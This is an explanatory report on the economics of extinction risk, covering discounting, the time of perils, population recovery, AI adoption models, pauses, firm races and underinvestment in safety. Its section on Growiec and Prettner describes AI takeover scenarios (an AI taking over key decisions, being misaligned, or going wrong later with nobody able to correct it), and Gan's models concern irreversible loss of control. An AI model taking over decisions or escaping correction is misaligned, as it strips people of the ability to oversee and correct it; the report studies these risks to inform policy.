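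One argument for discounting future lives at the same rate as money is that a charity would otherwise have reason to delay forever. Suppose it can save a life for $5,000. With $1 million, it could save 200 people today, or invest the money at 5 per cent for 50 years and save nearly 2,300, if the cost stayed the same. If a life saved later counts just as much, the charity should wait. After 50 years it should wait again for the same reason, so it never saves anyone. Discounting lives at 5 per cent too would remove the gain from waiting. But the argument is weak for extinction, because a fund that grows for 50 years is useless if humanity dies out after 20.

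Another objection is that a ρ of zero would require too much sacrifice from people today. At a 5 per cent return, a dollar saved now becomes about $131 in a century. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, its recipients will be about seven times as rich as we are. With a γ of 1, they would still gain 18 times as much welfare from the money as we lost by saving it. A zero rate therefore implies that present generations should make large sacrifices for much richer descendants, which hardly anyone does. Supporters of a zero rate can reply that people's savings show how much they care about their descendants, not how much those descendants matter.

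### How many lives are at stake?

About 100 billion people have lived so far, according to *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021). The table compares several estimates of how many people are still to come. The two rows for Earth assume that 8 billion people are alive at any time and that each lives for 80 years.

| Estimate | Future lives |
|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth for 1.6 million years | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
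| Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate | At least 10¹⁶ |
| Humanity stays on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁷ |
| Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill | 10²⁴ |
| Newberry, very pessimistic about expansion into space | 10²⁸ |
| Newberry | 10³⁰ |

Newberry gets such large numbers mainly from futures in which humanity spreads to other galaxies and most people exist in digital form. The estimate of 10³⁰ is an expected value, so a small chance of an enormous population can account for most of it. Anyone who doubts that digital minds would have welfare has reason to use a much lower figure.

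Matheny's 2007 calculation for asteroids didn't need space settlement. Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, explain that Matheny did not discount and assumed that humanity would otherwise last as long as *Homo erectus*, which leaves about 1.6 million years. If the risk of extinction from asteroids is one in a million per century and ten billion people are alive at any time, halving that risk for a century saves an average of

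$$10^{10}\times(1.6\times10^{6})\times10^{-6}\times0.5=8\times10^{9}$$

years of life. A programme that did this for $20 billion would pay $2.50 for each year. If we discount future years of life by 1 per cent a year, the price rises to about $63,000, and at 5 per cent it is about $1 million.

### Does the danger ever pass?

Matheny assumed that humanity would have a very long future if it avoided the preventable dangers of this century. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much depends on this. Suppose each century of human existence is worth *v* and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. If humanity gets through this century, then this century and all later ones have an expected value of *v*/*r*. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of getting through it by *r*, so the gain is

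$$r\times\frac{v}{r}=v$$

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, removing it for one century adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5*v*. If the risk is 1 per cent, removing it for one century adds one point to the chance of a future worth 100*v*. Both reductions are worth *v*, because when the risk is higher, prevention raises the chance of survival by more, but the future it saves is shorter.

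The value of a single century, *v*, is still large: with 8 billion people alive, it is 800 billion years of life. But reducing this century's risk by a trillionth of its size would be worth less than one year of life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting a few people out of poverty might do more good.

The result also shows that it is inconsistent to assume both a high permanent risk and a vast future. If humanity faced a one-in-six risk of extinction every century, its chance of lasting 100,000 years would be about one in 10⁷⁹. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to average only about 0.007 per cent per century.

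Thorstad tried several changes to the model. In one, later centuries are worth more, with the tenth worth ten times as much as this one and the hundredth 100 times as much. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth this century is then worth 0.5*v* instead of 0.1*v*. In another, value doesn't grow, but the risk is cut by a tenth in every future century. That is worth only about 0.56*v*.

The answer changes much more if the danger is temporary, an idea known as the **time of perils**. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. If humanity survives this century, its future is worth 1,000*v*, so removing the present risk adds a sixth of that, or about 167*v*. The table shows how this value changes if the dangerous period lasts longer or the later risk is different.

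| How long the risk stays at one in six | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 17*v* | 167*v* | 1,667*v* |
| 5 centuries | 8.6*v* | 81*v* | 804*v* |
| 20 centuries | 1.5*v* | 6.2*v* | 53*v* |
| 50 centuries | 1.0*v* | 1.0*v* | 1.2*v* |

Reducing risk today has astronomical value only if the danger ends fairly soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad doubts both, because future technology may be even more dangerous. Some writers expect humanity to grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks their arguments lack detail. Even if all countries united, for example, the world government would represent only 20 times as many people as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population. It might therefore care 20 times as much about preventing extinction, which is far too little to reduce the risk by the amount required.

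Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by helping people control other risks. This is a serious gap, since most forecasters consider AI the largest danger, and much of that danger may come from the transition to superintelligence. Someone who gave only a 10 per cent chance to the case worth 167*v*, and otherwise expected constant risk, would still value removing this century's risk at almost 18*v*.

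Tseng and colleagues found much the same pattern as Thorstad without using his formula. They calculated how much longer humanity would survive on average if it halved all risks of human origin from 2026 to 2125. The gain fell from 49 years at a yearly risk of about 0.07 per cent to 35 years at about 1.5 per cent, because at high yearly risks humanity may still die out partway through the century. Thorstad's model gives a gain of 50 years for halving one century's risk.

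Tseng and colleagues were surprised that the result hardly changed when they looked only 10,000 years ahead instead of 1.6 million. Thorstad's model explains this by showing that humanity is very unlikely to last 10,000 years if the yearly risk never falls.

They also found that the benefit falls as the discount rate rises, but they could test only very low rates. Above 0.0001 per cent a year, their model sometimes gave a negative value for making humanity safer, partly because it considers only futures in which humanity dies out within 1.6 million years. A simpler calculation without that limit works at ordinary rates. If the risk of extinction is one in six per century, then without discounting, halving it for 100 years adds 48 years of human survival. Discounting reduces the gain to 29 years at 0.1 per cent, less than five years at 1 per cent and about four months at 5 per cent.

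### Would the survivors rebuild?

Parfit's argument also depends on the population recovering after a disaster that leaves survivors. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept the total view and a ρ of zero for the sake of argument, then ask whether standard population models predict a recovery.

One way to compare disasters is to divide the share of all present and future lives lost by the share of present lives lost. For extinction the ratio is 100/100, or 1. If a disaster kills half of humanity and the population soon recovers, the ratio is close to zero. If the population stays at half of what it would have been, the ratio is again 1, and preventing that disaster is as good a use of money as preventing extinction.

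The three models they consider give different answers:

- **Malthusian model:** natural resources limit the population. After a plague, each survivor has more land and can afford more children, so the population returns to its old size.
- **Social norms:** people have as many children as their culture considers normal. A disaster doesn't change this, so the population never catches up.
- **Barro–Becker model:** parents weigh the benefits of having children against the cost. A shortage of workers raises wages, which makes it more expensive to take time off to raise children. With typical values, the population partly recovers if a disaster kills less than 13 per cent of people, but after a larger one the long-run loss is even greater than the initial loss.

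If social norms determine family size, Parfit's conclusion is wrong even on the total view. A war that killed 99 per cent of people would also prevent 99 per cent of future lives, and killing the survivors too would prevent only the remaining 1 per cent.

A disaster that destroys buildings and machines in the same proportion as people could also have permanent effects. Each survivor would have as much equipment as before, so wages would stay the same and people would have no new economic reason to have larger families.

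Alexandrie and Eden use the same reasoning to propose an alternative to extinction prevention. They consider saving a life with malaria nets for $5,000 and adding $40,000 of capital so that the extra person doesn't leave everyone else with less. If this made the population permanently larger and the future would otherwise hold 10²⁴ lives, each $100 would add about 275 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $100 on biosecurity would add 200 million. Alexandrie and Eden don't take their figure literally, since it requires the Barro–Becker model to hold forever.

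That requirement is a good reason to doubt the rival programme, because family norms can change within a few generations and so are unlikely to preserve the effect of one disaster for a million years. The Malthusian model fits rich countries poorly today, because people there have become richer while having fewer children. But if humanity eventually runs short of land or energy, the model might apply to most of the people who will ever live, and an early gap in population would close.

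The comparison also assumes that governments already spend their safety budgets where each extra dollar saves the most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments neglect the largest catastrophes even by that standard. If so, money for preventing extinction could do more good than the ratios suggest.

### Counting animals

All these sums leave out animals. Including them could reduce the value of human survival or even make it negative. Roughly 30 billion farmed land animals, most of them chickens, are alive at any time, compared with 8 billion people. If a typical year of human life is worth 1 unit of welfare and a typical year on a farm is worth −0.3, people contribute 8 billion units a year and farmed animals −9 billion. On a total view that included both, each year of the present world would then be a net loss.

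Nobody knows how to compare a chicken's welfare with a person's, and an estimate of −0.1 instead of −0.3 would make the total positive again. Human extinction would end farming but leave more room for wild animals, whose lives might also contain more suffering than pleasure. People might give up factory farming within a century or two, or take it to other planets. A large future makes human survival more valuable only if that future is good on balance. If animals count, that depends partly on how people treat them.

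## Economic growth against extinction risk

Asteroids bring no economic benefits, so the only cost of defending against one is the money spent on the defence. Avoiding the danger from advanced AI could also mean giving up the wealth and longer lives that AI might bring.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers a technology that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each year of use. A society decides how many years to use the technology and, if it survives, keeps the level of consumption it has reached.

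Jones's working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), derives a simple rule. Let *g* be the growth rate, δ (delta) the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

$$\delta v\le g$$

The left side is the expected loss of life, and the right side is the gain in consumption. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption. Since 0.01 × 6 is less than 0.10, people should start using the technology. As they grow richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and they should stop when *v* reaches 10.

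How long that takes depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is 1 (log utility), *v* rises by one each time consumption grows 2.7-fold, so rising from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. People run the technology for 40 years and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when consumption is 57 per cent higher, so people stop after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

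The difference arises because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With a γ of 2, yearly utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. They would be risking 6 units a year to gain less than 1. Log utility has no ceiling, so enough extra consumption can justify almost any gamble.

### A single gamble

In a fuller version of the model, the risk of extinction comes only once, when society adopts AI. Consumption grows by 2 per cent a year without AI. With AI, it either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite immediately, a case Jones calls a singularity. AI might also cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

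| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The middle row is easy to work out by hand. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year after allowing for births, and the death rate adds another 1 per cent. Total welfare is then

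$$W=\frac{7}{0.02}-\frac{1}{0.02+g}$$

Without AI, *g* is 0.02 and welfare is 350 − 25, or 325. With AI, *g* is 0.10 and welfare is 350 − 8.3, or 341.7. The gamble is worthwhile if the chance of survival times 341.7 exceeds 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent. Infinite consumption would remove the second term, but that would raise welfare only to 350 and the highest acceptable risk to 7.1 per cent.

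If people live longer, both 0.02s in the formula become 0.015. Welfare with 10 per cent growth is then 466.7 − 8.7, or 458, and the acceptable risk is 29 per cent. Longer lives add 116 units of welfare, while infinite consumption adds only 25, because the ceiling on utility limits how good a year of life can be but not how many years people live.

Part of this gain comes from a larger population, because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while deaths fall. The larger population matters most when the discount rate is low. In one calculation with much less discounting and a γ of 2, people would accept a 91 per cent risk for infinite consumption and longer lives. That result depends on the population growing half a percentage point faster forever, which would make it almost 150 times larger after 1,000 years. With no discounting and a constant number of births, Jones finds that doubling the length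 of life justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

In this model, as in Jones's spending model, extinction is only as bad as the individual deaths added together, so anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that should accept less risk than the table shows.

### When people would prefer not to build it

Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also allow for dangers that appear long after people adopt AI. They study transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Its outcome depends on four probabilities, each of which assumes that events have led that far:

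- *p*₁, that transformative AI arrives
- *p*₂, that it takes over the most important decisions
- *p*₃, that it is misaligned from the start
- *p*₄, that an initially aligned AI goes wrong later and nobody can correct it

The chance of disaster is then

$$p_1p_2p_3+p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

If all four probabilities are 50 per cent, the resulting probability is about 19 per cent. An AI could cause disaster even if its makers had tried to give it human values. It might maximise a measure of wellbeing that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water. The side effects of rapid growth might build up unnoticed, or the AI might stop working after people had come to depend on it completely.

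Growiec and Prettner assume that economic growth would explode only after an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. So even in their best outcome, humans permanently lose control to an AI, though one whose goals include human flourishing.

They compare growth of 1.75 per cent a year without a takeover with growth of 5 to 40 per cent after one. The table uses their results for 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate. If the risk is higher than the table shows, or extinction comes sooner, people would prefer that nobody built transformative AI.

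| γ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date if extinction is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

With a γ of 2, a 0.003 per cent chance of immediate extinction is enough to rule out building transformative AI at every growth and discount rate they tried. They also consider a yearly risk of extinction that keeps rising as people get richer, and find that building the AI is almost never worthwhile with a γ of 1.5 or 2.

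These limits are far stricter than Jones's, mainly because Growiec and Prettner place a much higher value on being alive. They set utility to zero when consumption is 1, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000. This figure appears to be in dollars, in which case life would be worth living on anything above $1 a year. With these numbers, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption when γ is 1.5 and about 47,000 when γ is 2, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value of six and changing nothing else raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent when γ is 1.5, and from 0.001 per cent to about 8 per cent when γ is 2.

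Growiec and Prettner also ask what people would pay to remove the risk of extinction if nobody could stop AI development. With a γ of 1, people would give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at 30 per cent growth their consumption would return to today's level in about seven years.

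### When slowing down is more dangerous

In both of these models, a world that rejects AI faces no risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a world that already has dangerous technology. It distinguishes between **state risk**, which comes from the technology a society has, and **transition risk**, which comes from developing more technology.

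If there is only state risk, the total danger depends on how long society spends at each level of technology, *A*. Adding up the hazard rate δ(*A*) over all those levels gives

$$X=\int\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

where *Ȧ* is the speed of progress. The chance of survival is *e*^(−*X*). Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage that takes 100 years and carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year. *X* is 0.2, so the total risk is about 18 per cent. Moving twice as fast halves *X* and lowers the total to 9.5 per cent. Stopping halfway would make extinction certain eventually, because the yearly risk would never end.

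Faster progress can therefore raise the risk over the next decade and still lower the total. It helps only if a safer stage lies ahead, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth could bring one about. In their model, a society chooses what share *x* of its possible consumption to enjoy and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

$$\delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

where β is larger than α, so technology adds to the danger but sacrifice can more than offset it. A poor society sets *x* at 1, and its risk rises as technology improves. A richer one gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it gives up a growing share.

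For example, suppose γ is 2, α is 1 and β is 2, and society is already so rich that further growth hardly changes the value of its future. When technology becomes eight times as productive, the best choice is to cut *x* to a quarter of its previous level. Consumption still doubles, while the hazard rate falls by half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in risk an existential risk Kuznets curve. Pollution can follow a similar path as a country develops. The risk falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting survival only if γ is above 1.

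A forum *Summary* of *High risk, low reward* reports that Thorstad considered an earlier version of this model the best argument that the present danger is temporary. Thorstad objected that it linked the danger to consumption, when the worst risks probably come from technology itself. The 2024 model links risk to technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers the criticism, but it still assumes that someone sets sensible safety policy for the whole society.

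Faster growth can also raise the total risk. It may speed up technology without speeding up safety measures, which leaves less time to develop them. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety improves at a fixed pace, and survival is possible only if technology advances slowly enough.

Developing technology faster may also be dangerous in itself. If developing each of 100 new technologies carries a 0.2 per cent risk, the total risk is 18 per cent whether the work takes ten years or 100. But if doubling the pace makes each technology twice as dangerous, perhaps because people test it less carefully, the total rises to 33 per cent.

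In a 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, beyond which it still makes them richer but increases the risk.

This argument supports speeding up technology in general, but it doesn't show that speeding up AI alone would make people safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower AI risk by about 1 per cent. If that risk is 10 per cent, the delay lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. An extra year of exposure to natural dangers adds only about 0.0001 points, and engineered pandemics add about 0.03 on Ord's estimate. The delay would still lower the total risk, unless it reduced AI risk by less than a third as much as the paper assumes.

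### Waiting to learn

A society that doesn't know how dangerous a technology is may be able to find out before adopting it everywhere. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how fast to adopt such a technology and finds that adoption should usually start slowly and then speed up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

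In Jones's figures for a γ of 2, waiting to build AI can be better than building it now or never building it. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is either 1 or 20 per cent, with equal probability, and ten years of research would reveal which. Expected welfare is 306 if AI is built now, 325 if it is never built, and 329 if we wait ten years and build it only if the risk is 1 per cent.

Jones left out the option of waiting, but Tom Houlden (2024) added it to the model in a forum post. A coding error affected the original results. In the corrected version, a pause is best in some cases.

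Research can reduce a danger as well as measure it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose AI fully automates software engineering and, if development continues at full speed, surpasses top human experts 18 months later. The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that this has a 75 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of control of AI. That figure is much higher than most estimates, and it refers to disempowerment rather than extinction.

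Gan asks whether a regulator could promise to keep the monthly risk from each of three companies below about 1.6 per cent without delaying AI by more than a year. The delay is limited so that a rival can't overtake the companies. Without safety research, the final system would carry 57 times the permitted risk. Research would have to halve the risk almost six times, and each halving takes at least 2.9 months even with all of a company's computing power. In total, the research would take at least about 17 of the 30 months that the deadline allows.

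In one plan that works, the company spends the first year entirely on safety and then resumes development. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. This cuts the risk to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

The plan succeeds only if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes. If it is less than 57 per cent as productive, no plan could keep both promises. Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan inferred the assumed value from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a stricter regime would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent.

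The effect of a pause also depends on its timing. In Gan's main scenario, a one-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to about 72 per cent, even at the usual level of safety research. The same pause after month 16 would raise the risk, because the company would already be running a dangerous system and would have little development left to make safer. But early research may be less useful if stronger AI makes better safety tools and old methods stop working. In one such case, the best time for a year-long pause is after about nine months.

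Companies may not slow down unless their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that would both lose their profits in a disaster. The firms race if the danger is low enough and hold back if it is high enough. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress.

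### Which disagreement matters most

The models disagree about where the danger comes from and what happens during a delay.

| Model | Source of danger | Effect of waiting | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Adopting AI | No danger, but people miss out on growth and longer lives | Accept a risk of a few per cent for growth if γ is 2 or 3, and over 25% for longer lives |
| Growiec and Prettner | AI takeover, immediately or later | No danger, but people miss out on growth | Accept almost no risk if γ is above 1 |
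| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Existing technology and the development of more | Longer exposure to existing dangers | Keep growing, unless speed itself adds too much danger |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Harms of unknown size | People learn how large the harms are | Adopt slowly at first, then faster |
| Gan | Running AI and making it stronger | Safety research can catch up, but existing AI remains dangerous | Pause early, if safety research is productive enough |

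The disagreement about waiting matters most. The next table uses Jones's model with 10 per cent growth to compare the welfare from four choices. It assumes that AI carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction if people build it now, and that nothing else causes extinction while they wait. The highest number in each row is the best choice.

| Assumptions | Build now | Wait ten years, risk stays at 10% | Wait ten years, risk falls to 3% | Never build |
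|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ of 2 | 308 | 308 | 328 | 325 |
| γ of 2, AI doubles life expectancy | 412 | 394 | 420 | 325 |
| γ of 1.01 | 484 | 459 | 490 | 350 |

If waiting doesn't reduce the risk, people should never build the AI when γ is 2 and life expectancy doesn't rise, but should build it now in the other two cases. If ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 3 per cent, waiting is best in all three cases. So people who disagree about how much prosperity is worth could agree to wait, provided they expected the research to work.

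## Why markets and governments spend too little on survival

Waiting for safety research helps only if someone does the research and rivals don't use the time to race ahead. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh gives five reasons why companies and governments do less to reduce the risk than the size of the loss would justify. People not yet born have no say, each country can leave others to pay, new capabilities earn more than safeguards, nobody can measure the risk well, and politicians get more credit for responding to disasters than for preventing them.

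### Capability and defence

Leigh treats the hazard rate *h* as the result of a contest between two stocks:

$$h=h(A,D)$$

*A* is dangerous capability, such as more autonomous AI systems or cheaper DNA synthesis, and raises the risk. *D* is defensive capacity, such as alignment research, disease surveillance and vaccines that scientists can adapt quickly, and lowers it. Spending on prevention, *M*, can slow the growth of *A*, build up *D*, or do both:

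$$\frac{dh}{dM}=\frac{\partial h}{\partial A}\frac{\partial A}{\partial M}+\frac{\partial h}{\partial D}\frac{\partial D}{\partial M}$$

Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year multiplied by *A*/*D*, where *A* is the stock of capability, *D* is the stock of defences, and both start at 1. If capability triples while defences double, the hazard rises to 0.15 per cent a year. A society can therefore improve its defences every year and still become less safe if its capability grows faster.

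The two stocks are hard to separate in practice, so a large budget labelled "safety" may add to both *A* and *D*. Better models of how pathogens behave help both vaccine designers and attackers, and a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

### What one country gains

Preventing extinction is a global public good: it benefits every country, including those that don't help pay for it. Suppose that when the world spends *M* billion dollars a year on prevention, one more dollar is worth 500/*M* dollars to humanity. The world should then spend $500 billion a year. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people gets 4 per cent of the benefit. If it acts alone and counts only its own gain, it stops spending when another dollar would still bring the world $25.

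| Who decides | Share of the benefit | Total spending | World's gain from another dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries together | 100% | $500 billion | $1 |
| A country with 20% of the world's people | 20% | $100 billion | $5 |
| A country with 4% | 4% | $20 billion | $25 |
| A country with 0.3% | 0.3% | $1.5 billion | $333 |

These sums also can't be added together across countries. Once the largest country has spent $100 billion, another dollar from the 4 per cent country would bring that country only 20 cents in benefits, so it contributes nothing.

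An agreement to spend more could help every country. If the world consisted of 25 equal countries spending $20 billion in total, and each added a dollar, each would receive about $25 of benefit. But the temptation to cheat would grow as spending rose. At $100 billion, a country that secretly cut its contribution by a dollar would lose only 20 cents of benefit.

The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people but produces about a quarter of its output. Richer people will pay more to avoid the same risk, so the country's share of the benefit, measured in money, is nearer a quarter. If it counts only its own benefit, it should keep spending until another dollar would bring the world about $4 of benefit. Free-riding also can't explain why governments turn down spending whose benefits to their own citizens exceed its cost. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the benefits of spending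 a few billion dollars on AI safety could exceed the cost even if only American lives are counted.

If future generations also count, even the $500 billion is too low. People who don't yet exist can't vote, bargain or compensate anyone for protecting them, so their interests affect policy only as far as living people care about them.

### Insurance and liability

Insurers can cover house fires because only about one house in 300 burns in a given year, and the other owners' premiums pay for the damage. Extinction would kill every customer at once and leave nobody to pay or make a claim. A company could sell extinction policies without risk, but sensible people wouldn't buy them because nobody could ever collect.

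Liability fails for a similar reason. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a project with a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $5 billion. It has a financial reason to spend up to $5 billion on precautions when it should spend up to $50 billion. After extinction, no court would exist to award damages. The owners would die too, so they have a personal reason to be careful, but that reason reflects the value of their own lives, not everyone else's.

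The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes an accident that could have been far worse. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and a one-in-1,000 chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. At $2 million a life, extinction would cost $16 quadrillion, so the expected loss is $16 billion. To make the company bear that expected loss through damages for the smaller accident, a court would have to award $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay. If the chance of the smaller accident were one in ten, $160 billion would be enough. Such damages therefore suit dangers that are likely to cause smaller accidents first, and the court still has to estimate the chance of extinction.

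Governments can also require companies to insure against smaller accidents, as American nuclear plants must. An insurer that would have to pay for a laboratory leak or an AI cyberattack has reason to inspect the company first, and the precautions it requires might also prevent a worse disaster.

A tax avoids the problem of collecting money after the disaster. Jones has raised the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Gan also cites work showing that taxes are not enough when developers disagree about the risk. A developer who thinks the danger is close to zero may pay the tax and continue development.

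### When rivals hold back

A company that builds a more capable AI system can sell it, while much of the benefit from a new safety method goes to its rivals and the public. Even so, in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort. President Trump dismissed a slowdown as a gift to China, according to GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening, just wait until you see*.

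In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that care only about profit, safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays within what that knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits, and pausing removes the risk only once safety knowledge catches up.

Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20 per cent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 10 per cent, and safety improves at half of full speed. If both race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by 5 per cent. Assume also that the yearly chance of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety the firms get. The model then gives three cases:

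- **Below 5 per cent a year**, lasting restraint is impossible, because either firm would gain by racing.
- **Between 5 and 10 per cent**, the firms may either race or hold back.
- **Above 10 per cent**, racing regardless of the danger no longer pays, even against a rival that does so.

Hubinger estimates at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, or roughly 1 per cent a year, and these firms would race even if they believed that estimate. But if safety research moved at 90 per cent of full speed, keeping pace with it would slow growth only a little, and the two limits would fall to 1 and 2 per cent. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier and AI safer.

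Secrecy matters most when firms only slightly prefer restraint to racing. Suppose they discount future profits by 15 per cent a year and would both race forever if either broke the agreement. If the yearly chance of disaster is 7 per cent, restraint can last even when each firm learns of its rival's progress 4.7 years late. If the chance is 5.5 per cent, restraint can last only when the delay is no more than about a year.

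Firms that cared about the deaths as well as their profits would hold back at lower risks than these. But the model has only two firms, so it leaves out a newcomer with few profits to lose.

### Who gives up computing power

AI companies could speed up safety research by giving it more computing power, but they would have to take that power from serving customers or building stronger models. Gan starts with a company that uses 50 per cent of its computing power to improve its models, 45 per cent to serve customers and 5 per cent for safety. In the main scenario, which Gan also uses in a study of pauses, keeping this split for 18 months carries a 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI.

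Moving computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, lowers that chance to 51 per cent. Customers receive 11.5 per cent less service during the 18 months. If the original risk is 25 per cent, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent. Starting early helps because early research makes every later stage safer. Cutting work on stronger models as well would lower the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

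Taking computing power from customers costs less than slowing work on stronger models only if customers will get most of the computing power once the strongest model is finished, because they would then lose a lot from a delay. In the main scenario, their share must be above 63.5 per cent. Gan also tried figures from one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, slowing work on stronger models costs less.

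An AI company that put more into safety while its rivals did not would lose sales or fall behind, and most of the benefit would go to other people. A regulator could require every company to devote a minimum share of its resources to safety, but it would have to distinguish safety research from work that mainly makes models more capable. Cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running one, but not whether the job is for safety research.

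### Optimists decide, and prevention leaves no trace

Scarce data alone could lead policymakers to underestimate the risk of extinction, as Leigh warns, or just as easily to overestimate it. Competition gives a better reason to expect underestimates. Suppose a technology carries a 5 per cent risk, and five developers estimate it at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 per cent. They are right on average, but if each would go ahead at anything below 2 per cent, the one with the lowest estimate builds it, and everyone bears the risk. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

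Governments also neglect risks they have good reason to take seriously. SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika all came before Covid-19, yet many rich countries lacked protective equipment and tests in early 2020. A minister who prevents an outbreak by tightening access to dangerous gene sequences has nothing visible to show for it, unlike one who opens a field hospital. Voters have little reason to study such risks, because one person's vote has little effect on the risks.

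Prevention is still politically possible. Astronomers have found nearly all the largest asteroids that might threaten Earth, although few voters could name a benefit they got from the search. It was cheap and didn't threaten anyone's profits. Ten governments and blocs have also formed a network of AI safety institutes to share research and testing. Leigh suggests that a smaller country such as Australia specialise in one area, like biosecurity or AI testing.

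### Does fear of extinction make people careless?

If voters and investors came to believe that extinction was likely, they might become less willing to invest in anything. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares the risk of one person's death with the risk of everyone's. Someone who cares only about themselves discounts the future for both risks. If they care about their descendants as much as themselves, and births replace deaths in the population, they can ignore the risk of their own death because their children will enjoy what they leave. They still discount the future for the risk of extinction, which would kill their descendants too.

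A higher risk of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in a sea wall or a pension fund, because people may not survive to benefit. Growiec and Prettner conclude that it also weakens the incentive to prevent extinction, but a prevention programme reduces the risk itself, and can reduce it by more when the risk is higher.

The table compares these effects, assuming that people also discount future welfare by 2 per cent a year for other reasons and that each year of human existence is equally good. One unit is the value of one year now.

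| Yearly extinction risk | Value today of $1,000 due in 50 years | Value of humanity's future | Gain from halving the risk permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $350 | 47.6 | 1.2 |
| 1% | $220 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
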